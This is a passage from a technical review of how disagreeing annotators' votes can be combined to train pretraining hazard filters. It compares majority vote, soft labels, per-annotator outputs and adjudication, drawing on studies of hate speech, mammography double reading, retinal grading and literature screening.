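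Annotator agreement on the test tweets made a bigger difference. The classifier trained on the 1,800 clearer tweets had an F1 of 0.86 on unanimous tweets, 0.77 on four-to-one votes and 0.57 on three-to-two votes, where guessing would score about 0.5. Some of that drop comes from the test labels, because another panel of five would often reverse a three-to-two vote. But the drop suggests that a filter's overall score is a poor guide to how well it handles contested documents.

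### Majority vote against weighted votes

In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (2022), Shin and Schoenauer Sebag at Twitter tried to improve on majority vote for "marginally abusive" tweets, which the platform might stop recommending but not delete. They trained BERT on about 380,000 tweets with 1.9 million individual labels. Only 2.5% of the test tweets were positive, which is closer to the likely base rate of hazards than the rate in most of these datasets.

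Majority vote performed about as well as Dawid and Skene's method, which weights annotators by their estimated error rates. With hard labels, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.681 for majority vote and 0.683 for Dawid and Skene's method. After tuning, which also allowed soft labels, the figures were 0.6854 and 0.6861, and repeated runs showed no significant difference. Two other methods for estimating annotators' reliability did worse. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that errors in estimating reliability may cancel out the benefit of using it. They also had so much data that training on 80% of it gave similar results, so better labels might matter more to a team with fewer documents.

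However, the test labels also came from majority vote, so if Dawid and Skene's method had correctly overturned some majorities, those corrections would have counted as errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* avoided this by simulating votes only for the training data and keeping the correct labels in the test set. Dawid and Skene's method improved F1 by 1.2 to 1.8 points for one type of classifier and changed it by less than a point for a simpler one. The gain on tweets could be smaller because real annotators may differ less in reliability than the simulated ones, but a majority-labelled test could easily hide a gain of that size.

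### New human labels for a safety classifier

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested their classifiers on outside benchmarks, which avoids the problem of training and test labels being made by the same rule. They relabelled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training classifiers to recognise harmful requests to chatbots. They chose prompts that were hard to classify, for which an earlier set of classifiers had predicted a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

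The new labels disagreed with the old ones on 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts, replacing the old labels with the new ones raised its mean F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the annotators' descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822.

Ferrao and colleagues credit the improvement to "aggregated human annotations", but only 225 of the 1,275 prompts had more than one annotation. The rest each had one student's label, typically chosen in about a minute. The experiment therefore compares new human labels with the dataset's original ones, and provides almost no evidence about how to combine conflicting votes. The gain is also small. Ferrao and colleagues give no margin of error for it, but the 95% intervals for two of their other classifiers extended about 0.012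 either side of the score, which is slightly more than the gain.

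## Experiments with soft labels and models of single annotators

The rules tested in the previous section all produce a label of 0 or 1. Other researchers train on the individual votes, either by using vote shares as labels or by modeling each annotator separately. Most of their experiments measure how closely a classifier's scores match the votes, which is a form of calibration. Only one of the training experiments below gives enough detail to calculate both recall and false positives for its whole test set, and its results conflict.

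### Three ways to keep the votes

The simplest method applies the usual cross-entropy loss to the vote share, which is 0.4 for the virology paper. Engineers can also treat every vote as a separate training example. The paper then appears five times, twice with the label 1 and three times with the label 0, and its total loss is five times as large. Both methods pull the score towards 0.4, but separate votes give a document with ten readers twice the weight of a document with five. A team that sends difficult documents to extra readers would therefore also give those documents extra weight in training.

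A variant avoids this by drawing one vote per document at random on each pass over the training data. The virology paper has a 0.4 chance of getting the label 1 each time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that the expected loss is the same as with the soft label. The random draws only add noise to each training step. This noise is proportional to 0.4 × 0.6 for the virology paper and zero for a document on which everyone agreed, so it comes only from contested documents.

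The third method gives the classifier one output per annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known designs, which Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed in 2022. Engineers can train a separate model on each annotator's labels, or let all the annotators share the network that reads the text and give each one a separate final layer. Each output learns only from the documents that its annotator labelled. For the virology paper, the output for an expert who has worked with the more dangerous virus might be 0.9, and the others might be 0.2. A soft label would not show which expert flagged the paper. To use this method, the team must record who labelled each document and collect enough labels from each person.

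### Where the methods come from

Soft labels became prominent through work on images. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trace this work to Peterson and colleagues, who in 2019 released CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 50 votes on each of 10,000 small photographs. Peterson's team showed that training on the votes was useful and had already tried drawing labels from them at random. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that a 2021 survey of language research by Uma and colleagues showed that soft labels generally improve calibration.

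The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks then had teams compete to predict how annotators voted. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) report in *What Majority Labels Hide* that the third edition scored predictions for categorical data by the Manhattan distance, which for two labels is twice the gap between the predicted and observed vote share. These competitions also score predictions of each annotator's own label.

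The choice of score can change which team wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite EXIST, a 2023 competition on detecting sexism, in which the team that did best on majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored the same task against the annotators' votes.

### Vote shares against majority labels

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10H ten times with each kind of label. The table shows its average loss against the full set of votes, its calibration error and its accuracy.

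| Training labels | Loss against the votes | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 0.070 | 85.7% |
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 0.019 | 86.9% |
| One vote drawn per pass | 0.505 | 0.019 | 87.0% |

Keeping the annotators' votes greatly improved calibration, but the method of feeding them to the classifier made almost no difference. The experiment did not measure recall or false positives, which have no obvious meaning when the task is to choose among ten kinds of object.

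Few hazard-labelling teams could afford 50 votes per document. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five votes per image, training on soft labels gave a loss of 0.586, and training on single votes drawn at random gave 0.560. With five votes, soft labels achieved about two thirds of the improvement over majority labels that they achieved with all the votes. Single votes did slightly better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons with 5 to 50 votes per image, but with only five runs per setting, none of these differences would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

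The gain depended on changing the labels often. Drawing one vote per image and keeping it for 50 passes before drawing another raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669. A large network can apparently memorise individual votes before they average out. This is a warning for a team with only one expert label per document, because it has no second vote to draw.

Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on 3,113 sentence pairs, 3,700 texts rated for politeness and 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs, chosen to include many that people found ambiguous. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the predictions from the annotators' votes, which is zero when the predicted and observed shares match. Soft labels reduced this divergence on all three datasets. They report an average reduction of 32%, but their detailed results show reductions of 13% for the sentence pairs, 16% for politeness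 and 32% for the photographs, an average of 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change detectably on the other two datasets.

These results again measure fit to the votes and don't include recall or false positives. Singh and colleagues also did not recalibrate the scores of the majority-trained classifiers they compared with soft labels. Majority labels are known to make scores too extreme, so a simple correction after training might have produced much of the same improvement.

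### Retraining or recalibrating

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five crowd workers had called cyberbullying, and trained classifiers to predict whether each comment was mild, moderate or severe. All five workers chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the comments.

Two of the classifiers differed only in whether they were trained on majority labels or vote shares. Bisharat and colleagues then adjusted the scores of both without retraining them, first with temperature scaling, which has one adjustable parameter, and then with a more flexible correction that has 12. They measured the remaining error with the Brier score. The lowest achievable score here was about 0.069, because even someone who knew how the whole pool of workers would divide could not predict exactly how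 five particular workers would vote. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap to that minimum each version closed.

| Training labels | Adjustment after training | Brier score | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority vote | Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Majority vote | 12 numbers, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
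| Vote shares | None | 0.155 | 62% |
| Vote shares | 12 numbers, fitted to vote shares | 0.137 | 70% |

Recalibrating the majority-trained classifier worked slightly better than retraining it on vote shares, and doing both added only three percentage points. Temperature scaling alone achieved 63% of the possible improvement on a dataset of ironic posts and 27% on a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots. Training on vote shares raised these to 67% and 32%. The 12-number correction also needed very little labelling, since fitting it to one vote per comment instead of five gave almost the same result.

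Retraining looks like a minor refinement partly because Bisharat and colleagues list it after recalibration. If they had started with vote-share training, recalibration would have looked minor, since it would have added only eight points to the 62% already achieved. Recalibration and vote-share training are largely substitutes. Recalibration takes much less work for a team that already has a working classifier, but a team training a new one can use vote shares with no extra work if it has them.

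However, the comparison doesn't address whether the ranking of documents improves, which is the most important question for a hazard filter. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes the order in which a classifier ranks documents, so a filter set to remove 1% of the corpus will remove the same documents before and after scaling. Recalibration makes it easier to read a score as a probability, but the filter can catch more hazards while removing the same number of benign documents only if the ranking changes.

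Retraining can change the ranking, but there is little evidence that it helped here. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three levels, was 0.685 with majority labels and 0.696 with vote shares. The 487 severe comments, the closest equivalent to hazards, did not clearly benefit. Before recalibration, F1 on them rose from 0.663 to 0.675. After recalibration, however, the majority-trained classifier fitted the votes on severe comments slightly better in six of ten tests. It also called more comments severe (4.4% against 3.5%). Bisharat and colleagues do not break this difference down into recall and false positives, so the additional severe labels could be mostly correct or mostly wrong.

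### Closer on contested texts, further off on clear ones

An average score over a whole dataset can hide worse performance on the clearest documents. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The researchers trained two language models in three ways: on majority labels, on vote shares, and with one output per annotator. They tested the models on each dialect and on all three together, which gave eight comparisons with majority labels for each of the other two methods.

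Soft labels brought the scores closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of the eight comparisons, and moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six. Macro-F1 on majority labels did not change detectably in any comparison.

Less extreme scores would produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.05 both to a comment that nobody flagged and to one that a single annotator of three flagged. Raising both scores to 0.15 moves the second closer to its vote share of 0.33 and the first further from its vote share of 0, but the classifier still can't tell the two comments apart. Consistent with this, the trained models were poor at identifying contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, they ranked the contested one as more uncertain 58–67% of the time, compared with 59–60% for a simple word-counting model.

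A hazard filter would process a very different mix of documents. A third of these comments were contested, while nearly all documents in a pretraining corpus are ones no expert would flag. If soft labels raised the scores of these benign documents even slightly and the developer left the threshold unchanged, the filter could remove more of them. A classifier trained on a realistic sample would probably learn to give most benign documents very low scores, but these experiments could not test that.

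Bazaid and Zubiaga report misses only for classifiers trained on majority labels. Those classifiers missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist and 31–56% of the comments that only two had. They give no matching breakdown for soft labels, so the effect of soft labels on recall is unknown.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo looked for a benefit on contested texts and found none. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained BERT in three ways and compared its accuracy on posts where the workers agreed and posts where they disagreed.

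| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Contested posts with a hateful majority | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Contested posts with an offensive majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong between hateful and offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

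Classifiers trained on majority labels and on soft labels both lost 22 points of accuracy on contested posts. Soft labels did not improve recall on contested hateful posts (third row), and the paper gives no false-positive rate. They made the classifier less confident when it confused hateful and offensive posts, so the only clear gain was again in calibration.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem and that dataset builders should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale. The accuracy figures are weak support for this conclusion. Accuracy is measured against the majority label, which is partly luck when the vote is split. If two thirds of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive, a new panel of three would have a hateful majority only 74% of the time. Even a classifier that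 predicted the exact proportions would therefore be marked wrong on about a quarter of such posts. Accuracy also depends only on the classifier's top choice, so a classifier gets no credit for predicting the vote shares correctly.

### The one result on recall

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that soft labels can reduce misses. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. At least three annotators looked for enthymemes in each of 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration, and two other people then reviewed the annotations. On the test tweets, recall rose from 0.608 with majority labels to 0.706 with soft labels. Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that majority vote suppresses borderline enthymemes and that soft labels let the classifier learn from them.

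This result comes from a test set of only 149 tweets, and the results on the other 1,333 tweets go the other way. It would be encouraging for hazard filters if it held up. Pastor and Oostdijk used the 1,333 tweets for cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of them and testing on the rest. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels |
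|---|---|---|
| Test tweets: recall | 31 of 51 (61%) | 36 of 51 (71%) |
| Test tweets: false-positive rate | 29 of 97 (30%) | 31 of 97 (32%) |
| Cross-validation: recall | 67.1% | 64.8% |
| Cross-validation: false-positive rate | 29.4% | 24.6% |

The improvement in recall comes from five tweets. In cross-validation, models trained on soft labels missed about ten more enthymemes than models trained on majority labels but raised about 42 fewer false alarms. Pastor and Oostdijk also used the cross-validation tweets to tune the models, so neither set of figures is decisive.

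The two classifiers also differed in their loss functions, not just their labels. The majority-trained classifier's loss gave extra weight to the rarer class, and the soft-label classifier's loss gave extra weight to difficult examples. Either weighting can shift all the scores up or down, which trades misses for false alarms at a fixed threshold. The soft labels were also probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method, not vote shares. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that their experiment can't isolate the effect of the disagreement. A better test would compare recall at the same false-positive rate.

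### One output per annotator

The HateXplain classifier with one output per annotator did best on unanimous posts and worst on contested ones. It had 106 outputs, one for each worker who labelled at least 50 training posts, and Muhumuza and colleagues averaged them to get a prediction. They point out that averaging can hide minority views even if the individual outputs have learned them. In the Arabic study, where the same three people labelled every comment in a dialect, separate outputs had the smallest average distance from the votes (0.470, against 0.486 for soft labels and 0.508 for majority labels). Macro-F1 again showed no clear change.

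Belay and colleagues report much larger gains. They used 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. Some annotators had labelled too few texts to be modelled well individually, so the team grouped annotators who tended to agree and gave each group its own output. On hate speech, macro-F1 averaged 73.9 with a separate output for each group and 61.2 with majority labels.

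Part of this gain seems to come from majority-trained classifiers that failed to learn. The largest difference was in isiZulu, where macro-F1 was 21.0 with majority labels and 89.7 with separate outputs. A classifier that gave every isiZulu text the same label could score about 20 to 23. In English, where about 9% of posts were hateful, the majority-trained classifier scored 47.4, almost exactly the score for never predicting hate. The median gain across the 13 hate-speech datasets was 6.4 points, half the average. Belay and colleagues tested all classifiers against majority labels and did not report recall or false-positive rates.

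All three teams averaged the outputs or took a majority vote, which discards most of the reason for keeping them separate. None tried acting on individual outputs, the use that would matter most for hazards. In the virology example, one output is 0.9 and four are 0.2, so the average is only 0.34, but a developer could remove any document with at least one output above 0.8. This would apply something like the any-flag rule after training, and the developer could change the rule later without retraining. The developer could also give a virologist's output more weight on virology papers.

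The harder problem is that a random sample contains too few hazards to estimate even one expert's recall reliably, let alone to learn what that expert notices and others miss. Separate outputs therefore look practical only for groups of experts, such as all the virologists, or for samples that a team has deliberately filled with suspicious documents.

### Disagreement is not the same as risk

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether the documents that divide experts are also the ones most worth a second look. The test used 142,658 online comments, each with the fraction of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav audited a cheap commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, rather than training a classifier on soft labels.

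Yadav compared two ways of choosing which comments to send to a person. The first used the model's uncertainty, measured by how close its probability of toxicity was to 0.5. The second asked the model about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measured how uncertain its answers were across them. The second method ranked a comment that strongly divided the raters above one that divided them less 75% of the time. The first did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On another dataset, about hate speech, the second method's advantage disappeared.

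The result reversed for reducing errors with high penalties. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for asking a person. Averaged over different amounts of human review, the penalty measure was 0.504 when comments were selected by the model's uncertainty, 0.542 when they were selected with the six questions and 0.546 when they were selected at random. The table shows why. Like Yadav, it treats the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic.

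| Fraction who call it toxic | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Cost of asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A comment that splits raters evenly should be removed automatically, because human review would not lower the expected cost. Review lowers it most when the fraction of raters who flag a comment is about 0.17. Five out of six raters agree at that point, but removing the comment and leaving it up have the same expected cost. Using the model's own uncertainty to choose comments for review worked well only by coincidence, because its scores were so inflated that a score of 0.5 corresponded to a fraction of 0.24, which is close to 0.17. Yadav therefore recommends that anyone with calibrated probabilities choose comments directly by expected cost.

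The same reasoning applies to hazards, where the threshold is much lower. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a document with two flags out of five had a 2.4% probability of being hazardous, and one with three flags had a 65% probability, although both split the annotators three to two. If removing a harmless document is a loss of 1 and keeping a hazard is a loss of 99, the filter should remove both documents, with expected losses of 0.98 for the first and 0.35 for the second. A perfect reviewer would therefore prevent almost three times as much expected loss by reading the document with two flags as by reading the one with three.

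Votes can still be very informative about risk if someone checks them against an outside standard. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three AI models that judge whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, is unsafe. One of the models can also answer "controversial", so there are 12 possible combinations of verdicts. The team measured how often each combination went with an unsafe label in two existing safety datasets, then grouped the combinations into five levels.

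| Verdicts of the three models | Unsafe requests | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Disputed, leaning safe | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Disputed, leaning unsafe | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| All unsafe | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The steady rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues used these same rates to form the groups. People who compared pairs of items provide a more independent check. When two items were at least two levels apart, these people judged the higher-level item riskier 80% of the time and the lower-level item riskier 6% of the time.

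This procedure gives a developer an estimate of the probability that a document with a given pattern of votes is hazardous, which a vote share alone can't provide. The percentages would not transfer to a pretraining corpus, where unsafe material is much rarer. The outside standard also consisted of other annotators' labels rather than measured harm. A hazard-labelling team could repeat the exercise with experts by sending a sample of documents with each vote pattern for careful adjudication.

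Wang and colleagues then trained new safety classifiers on the five levels, and these had a higher average F1 than classifiers trained on binary labels. They report F1 rather than separate recall and false-positive rates. They also added one output for each of the three models, and in the largest version these outputs matched the models' verdicts 81–90% of the time. Separate outputs can evidently learn different standards when there is enough data, but this training set had almost 1.3 million requests and responses with verdicts from all three models, far more than any panel of experts could label.

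### Does a hazard label record an opinion or apply a rule?

Many supporters of soft labels want more than better scores. Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, calls disagreement between annotators "human label variation" and argues that researchers should take it into account when they collect data, train models and test them. Perspectivists such as Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile go further and argue for keeping annotators' differing judgements at every stage. Bazaid and Zubiaga note that perspectivists do not limit this to the most subjective tasks. One reason to keep the differing judgements is that disagreement about some questions persists however many people answer, so it can't all be random error. Another is that the outvoted annotators may be the people the text is about, and a majority with no experience of a slur may be poor judges of the harm it does.

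The natural objection is that a safety policy needs one standard. A chatbot could perhaps respond differently to people with different values, but a pretraining filter either keeps the virology paper or removes it for everyone who will use the model. When experts tolerate different levels of risk, the developer still has to decide how much to accept, and should be able to explain that decision without referring to which experts happened to be on the panel.

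Perspectivists can reply that keeping the votes only postpones the decision until someone sets a threshold, and lets others see which votes the decision overrode. This is a good argument for storing every vote, but not for making the filter reproduce the experts' range of opinion.

Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation, which helps to separate the two positions. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the spread of their answers is part of the finding. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a rule someone else wrote, so a disagreement suggests that someone made a mistake, lacked information or found the rule unclear. Perspectivism fits descriptive annotation well. For example, if a survey asks whether people find a joke offensive, "40% do" is a complete answer.

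Hazard labels are meant to be prescriptive, so they should record whether a document meets the developer's policy, regardless of the expert's personal tolerance for risk. But an instruction such as "flag anything that could readily be misused" is so vague that experts have to rely on their own views. The labels are then descriptive, whatever the team intended, and it would be a mistake to treat flags from a minority of experts as errors.

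A written rule does not remove all disagreement either. Bisharat and colleagues' crowd workers had a rubric with examples but still agreed very little about severity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19). Bisharat and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the subjectivity of the task. That conclusion seems hasty, because a rubric with clear examples can still be vague about the cases between them, and crowd workers also make careless mistakes.

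The Arabic study provides a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from careless mistakes. Its annotators followed detailed guidelines, and when they saw 96 comments a second time, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average. If careless mistakes were equally likely on every comment, annotators would make them about 3.4% of the time, and these mistakes alone would make about 10% of comments contested, but 34% actually were. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect stable differences between annotators, although careless mistakes are probably more common on borderline comments than this calculation assumes.

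HateXplain offers a hint about what such differences involve, because its workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of each pair of workers on posts where workers disagreed about whether the text was hateful or merely offensive. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Workers who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. However, the posts are short, so some overlap was almost inevitable.

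Highlighting would be more informative on a long scientific paper. If two experts mark the same step in a virology protocol but only one flags the paper, they probably disagree about the policy or about how dangerous the step is. If only one marks the step, the other may have overlooked it, and an adjudicator can point that expert to the line and ask again.

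## Adjudication and either-reader rules in medical and literature screening

Breast-screening programmes have applied adjudication and a form of the any-flag rule to well over a million women. Breast screening resembles hazard labelling because experts examine many items to find a few positives and often disagree. In most of the studies below, screening found a cancer in fewer than 1% of women. But radiologists can learn far more about their mistakes than hazard experts can, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and cancer registries record tumours that appear after the readers saw nothing wrong. Researchers who screen abstracts for literature reviews do similar work and have also measured what they miss.

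### Two readers for each mammogram

In most European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Programmes differ in what happens when only one of them flags it. In the Dutch region that Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, either reader's flag was enough to call the woman back for more tests. In Germany, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes, one reader's suspicion leads to a conference between both readers and a head radiologist. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group. (Radiologists say that they "recall" a woman, which has nothing to do with a filter's recall.)

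Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Overall, a second reader increased the number of cancers found and the number of women called back. In programmes that arbitrated disagreements, the odds of finding a cancer still rose by 2% to 15%, while the odds of a call-back fell by 4% to 8%. The effect on call-backs varied considerably between studies.

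Later studies are much larger. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 English centres. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) did the same for Norway's programme, which settles disagreements by consensus. The table combines their counts with the Dutch ones and adds the rules each programme did not use.

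| Programme | Rule | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 805,206 women | First reader alone | 38,295 (4.8%) | at least 6,428 |
| | Either reader | 49,857 (6.2%) | at least 7,055 |
| | Arbitration (actual rule) | 32,863 (4.1%) | 7,055 |
| Netherlands, 99,013 screens | First reader alone | 2,928 (3.0%) | 616 |
| | Either reader (actual rule) | 3,540 (3.6%) | 698 |
| Norway, 487,118 women | Both readers | 14,204 (2.9%) | at least 2,327 |
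| | Either reader | 50,022 (10.3%) | at least 3,024 |
| | Consensus (actual rule) | 19,780 (4.1%) | 3,024 |

Some entries are minimums because nobody tested the women whom arbitration or consensus cleared.

English screening with arbitration called back 14% fewer women and found up to 10% more cancers than the first reader alone. With two readers, a majority vote requires both to flag a case. In the Norwegian figures, 697 of the 3,024 cancers (23%) were flagged by only one reader, so majority vote would have missed them all.

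The Dutch second reader added 612 call-backs, which found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. About one extra call-back in seven found a cancer. The added burden was modest relative to this gain, since 69% of the 612 women needed only further imaging and no biopsy.

At least one reader flagged 10.3% of women in Norway and 3.6% in the Dutch region, so the either-reader rule would have recalled far more women in Norway. The gap probably arises because readers adapt to the rule they work under, though the two programmes differ in other ways too. A Norwegian reader who scores a mammogram "probably benign" has flagged it, but a lone flag only starts a discussion, whereas a Dutch reader knows that a flag will bring the woman to hospital. A hazard-labelling team that collects flags for adjudication should therefore not assume that the same flags would suit the any-flag rule.

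Cancers that only one reader notices also tend to be milder. In England, the invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the rest, and more of the second reader's cancers were still confined to the milk ducts. Some might never have caused harm. When only one expert flags a document, the hazard could likewise be minor, but it could also be a serious one that only a specialist understands, and data on tumour size can't show which is more common.

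### Cancers that consensus dismissed

Norwegian readers disagreed about 35,818 women, 75% of whom were dismissed at consensus. Martiniussen and colleagues followed all the women for two years, until the next round of screening. The table compares outcomes for women flagged by one reader and women flagged by none.

| Result of the two readings | Women | Diagnosed with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One flag, called back | 8,810 | 697 (7.9%), at this screening |
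| One flag, dismissed | 27,008 | 340 (1.3%), in the next two years |
| No flags | 437,096 | 2,385 (0.5%), in the next two years |

Consensus clearly separated the more dangerous cases from the less dangerous ones. But the dismissed women still had more than twice the cancer rate of women whom no reader flagged. At the rate among unflagged women, about 147 of the dismissed women would have been diagnosed with cancer, which leaves roughly 190 cancers that a single reader may have spotted. The study linked flags to cancers only by woman, so some of those cancers may have been in another part of the breast or in the other breast.

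An older Dutch study avoids that problem because it matched cancers to the disputed spot. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, followed 65,779 women. The two readers disagreed on 332 of them and settled 149 of these cases by discussion. A panel of three radiologists examined the other 183 women and referred 89, of whom 20 had cancer. Of the 94 women the panel did not refer, three had cancer at the disputed spot at the next screening. Referring all 183 would have raised the referral rate only from 0.8% to 0.9% among women who had been screened before.

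Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Calling back all 27,008 dismissed Norwegian women would have meant about 79 call-backs for each cancer, even if all 340 cancers had already been visible, and a health service may reasonably decline to do that. But the cancer rate among these women, 1.3%, is above the 1% threshold at which the developer in the earlier example should remove a document. Adjudicators who apply the ordinary professional standard of "probably fine" could therefore be much too lenient for the developer's purposes.

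One compromise is to arbitrate only weak flags. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* (2015), Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues tested this on disputed findings that the flagging reader had rated as low suspicion. Arbitrating these cases lowered the call-back rate without lowering cancer detection. A labelling team could ask experts how confident they are in each flag, then accept a lone flag if the expert is confident and adjudicate it otherwise.

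### Retinal photographs settled by discussion

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a Google study, is an early and close parallel to hazard labelling because it examines labels for a classifier, whereas the mammography studies measure decisions about patients. The classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale, then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus.

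According to the final consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had caught 74% to 82% of them, and a majority vote of the three caught 88%. Discussion added the other 25 and removed ten false positives. The majority had graded 22 of the 25 added photographs as showing no disease.

These percentages measure how much discussion changed the labels, but not whether the changes were right, because the reference is the same three people's final opinion. The reasons for the changes are better evidence. A retina specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the majority label from a separate group of three general ophthalmologists differed from the consensus. The cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, in 69 of them, and disagreement over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, in another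 39. Adjudication handles these slips and gaps in knowledge best, because someone can point to the bulge or the dust.

Other disputes were about where one grade ends and the next begins. The specialists resolved many of these by agreeing on more precise definitions as they went along. Such definitions could be as useful to a hazard-labelling team as the corrected labels, since the team can give them to every later reader.

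Krause and colleagues then built a new classifier. They had about 1.67 million training photographs without adjudicated labels, and 3,737 adjudicated ones, equal to 0.22% of the training set. They did not train on the adjudicated photographs. They used them to choose between designs, such as different image resolutions and network architectures. Performance on moderate or worse disease rose from an AUC of 0.942 to 0.986 on the separate test photographs. (AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one.)

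The paper attributes a significant improvement to the small adjudicated set, but the new classifier also had more training data, sharper images and a newer architecture. Nobody built the same classifier with majority labels on the 3,737 photographs, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from adjudication.

A narrower result is more convincing. When the team raised the image resolution, the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease improved from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated labels, but only by about 1% against majority labels. The majority labels hid most of the improvement, probably because most graders missed the tiny lesions that only a sharper image reveals. Teams that build hazard filters make similar design choices, such as how much of a long paper the classifier reads at once. Testing against majority labels could lead them to reject a design that finds a single dangerous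 line in a methods section.

### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question. Researchers search databases, read thousands of titles and abstracts, and get the full text of anything that might be relevant. Handbooks recommend that two people screen each abstract independently.

Gerald Gartlehner's team compared single reviewers with pairs in a randomised trial with online volunteers. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that a single reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies on average and a pair missed 3%. The more exact figures were 13.4% and 2.5%. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, a pair would miss about 1.8%, so their mistakes seem to have overlapped only a little.

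Professionals do better on average but vary widely. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers four evaluations in which nine reviewers carried out 23 single screenings. The screenings missed a median of 5% of relevant studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience.

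One reviewer accounted for 21 of the 53 missed studies. This reviewer, who had a public-health degree and two years of screening experience, missed 11 of 19 relevant studies on a question about farming and food safety. The partner, a veterinarian with over five years' experience, missed two. The comparison can't separate the effect of specialist knowledge from that of practice, but the team would have learned little about either person from an average error rate. The same pair missed the fewest studies on the most narrowly defined question, which fits the finding that hazard experts agree more when the question is more specific.

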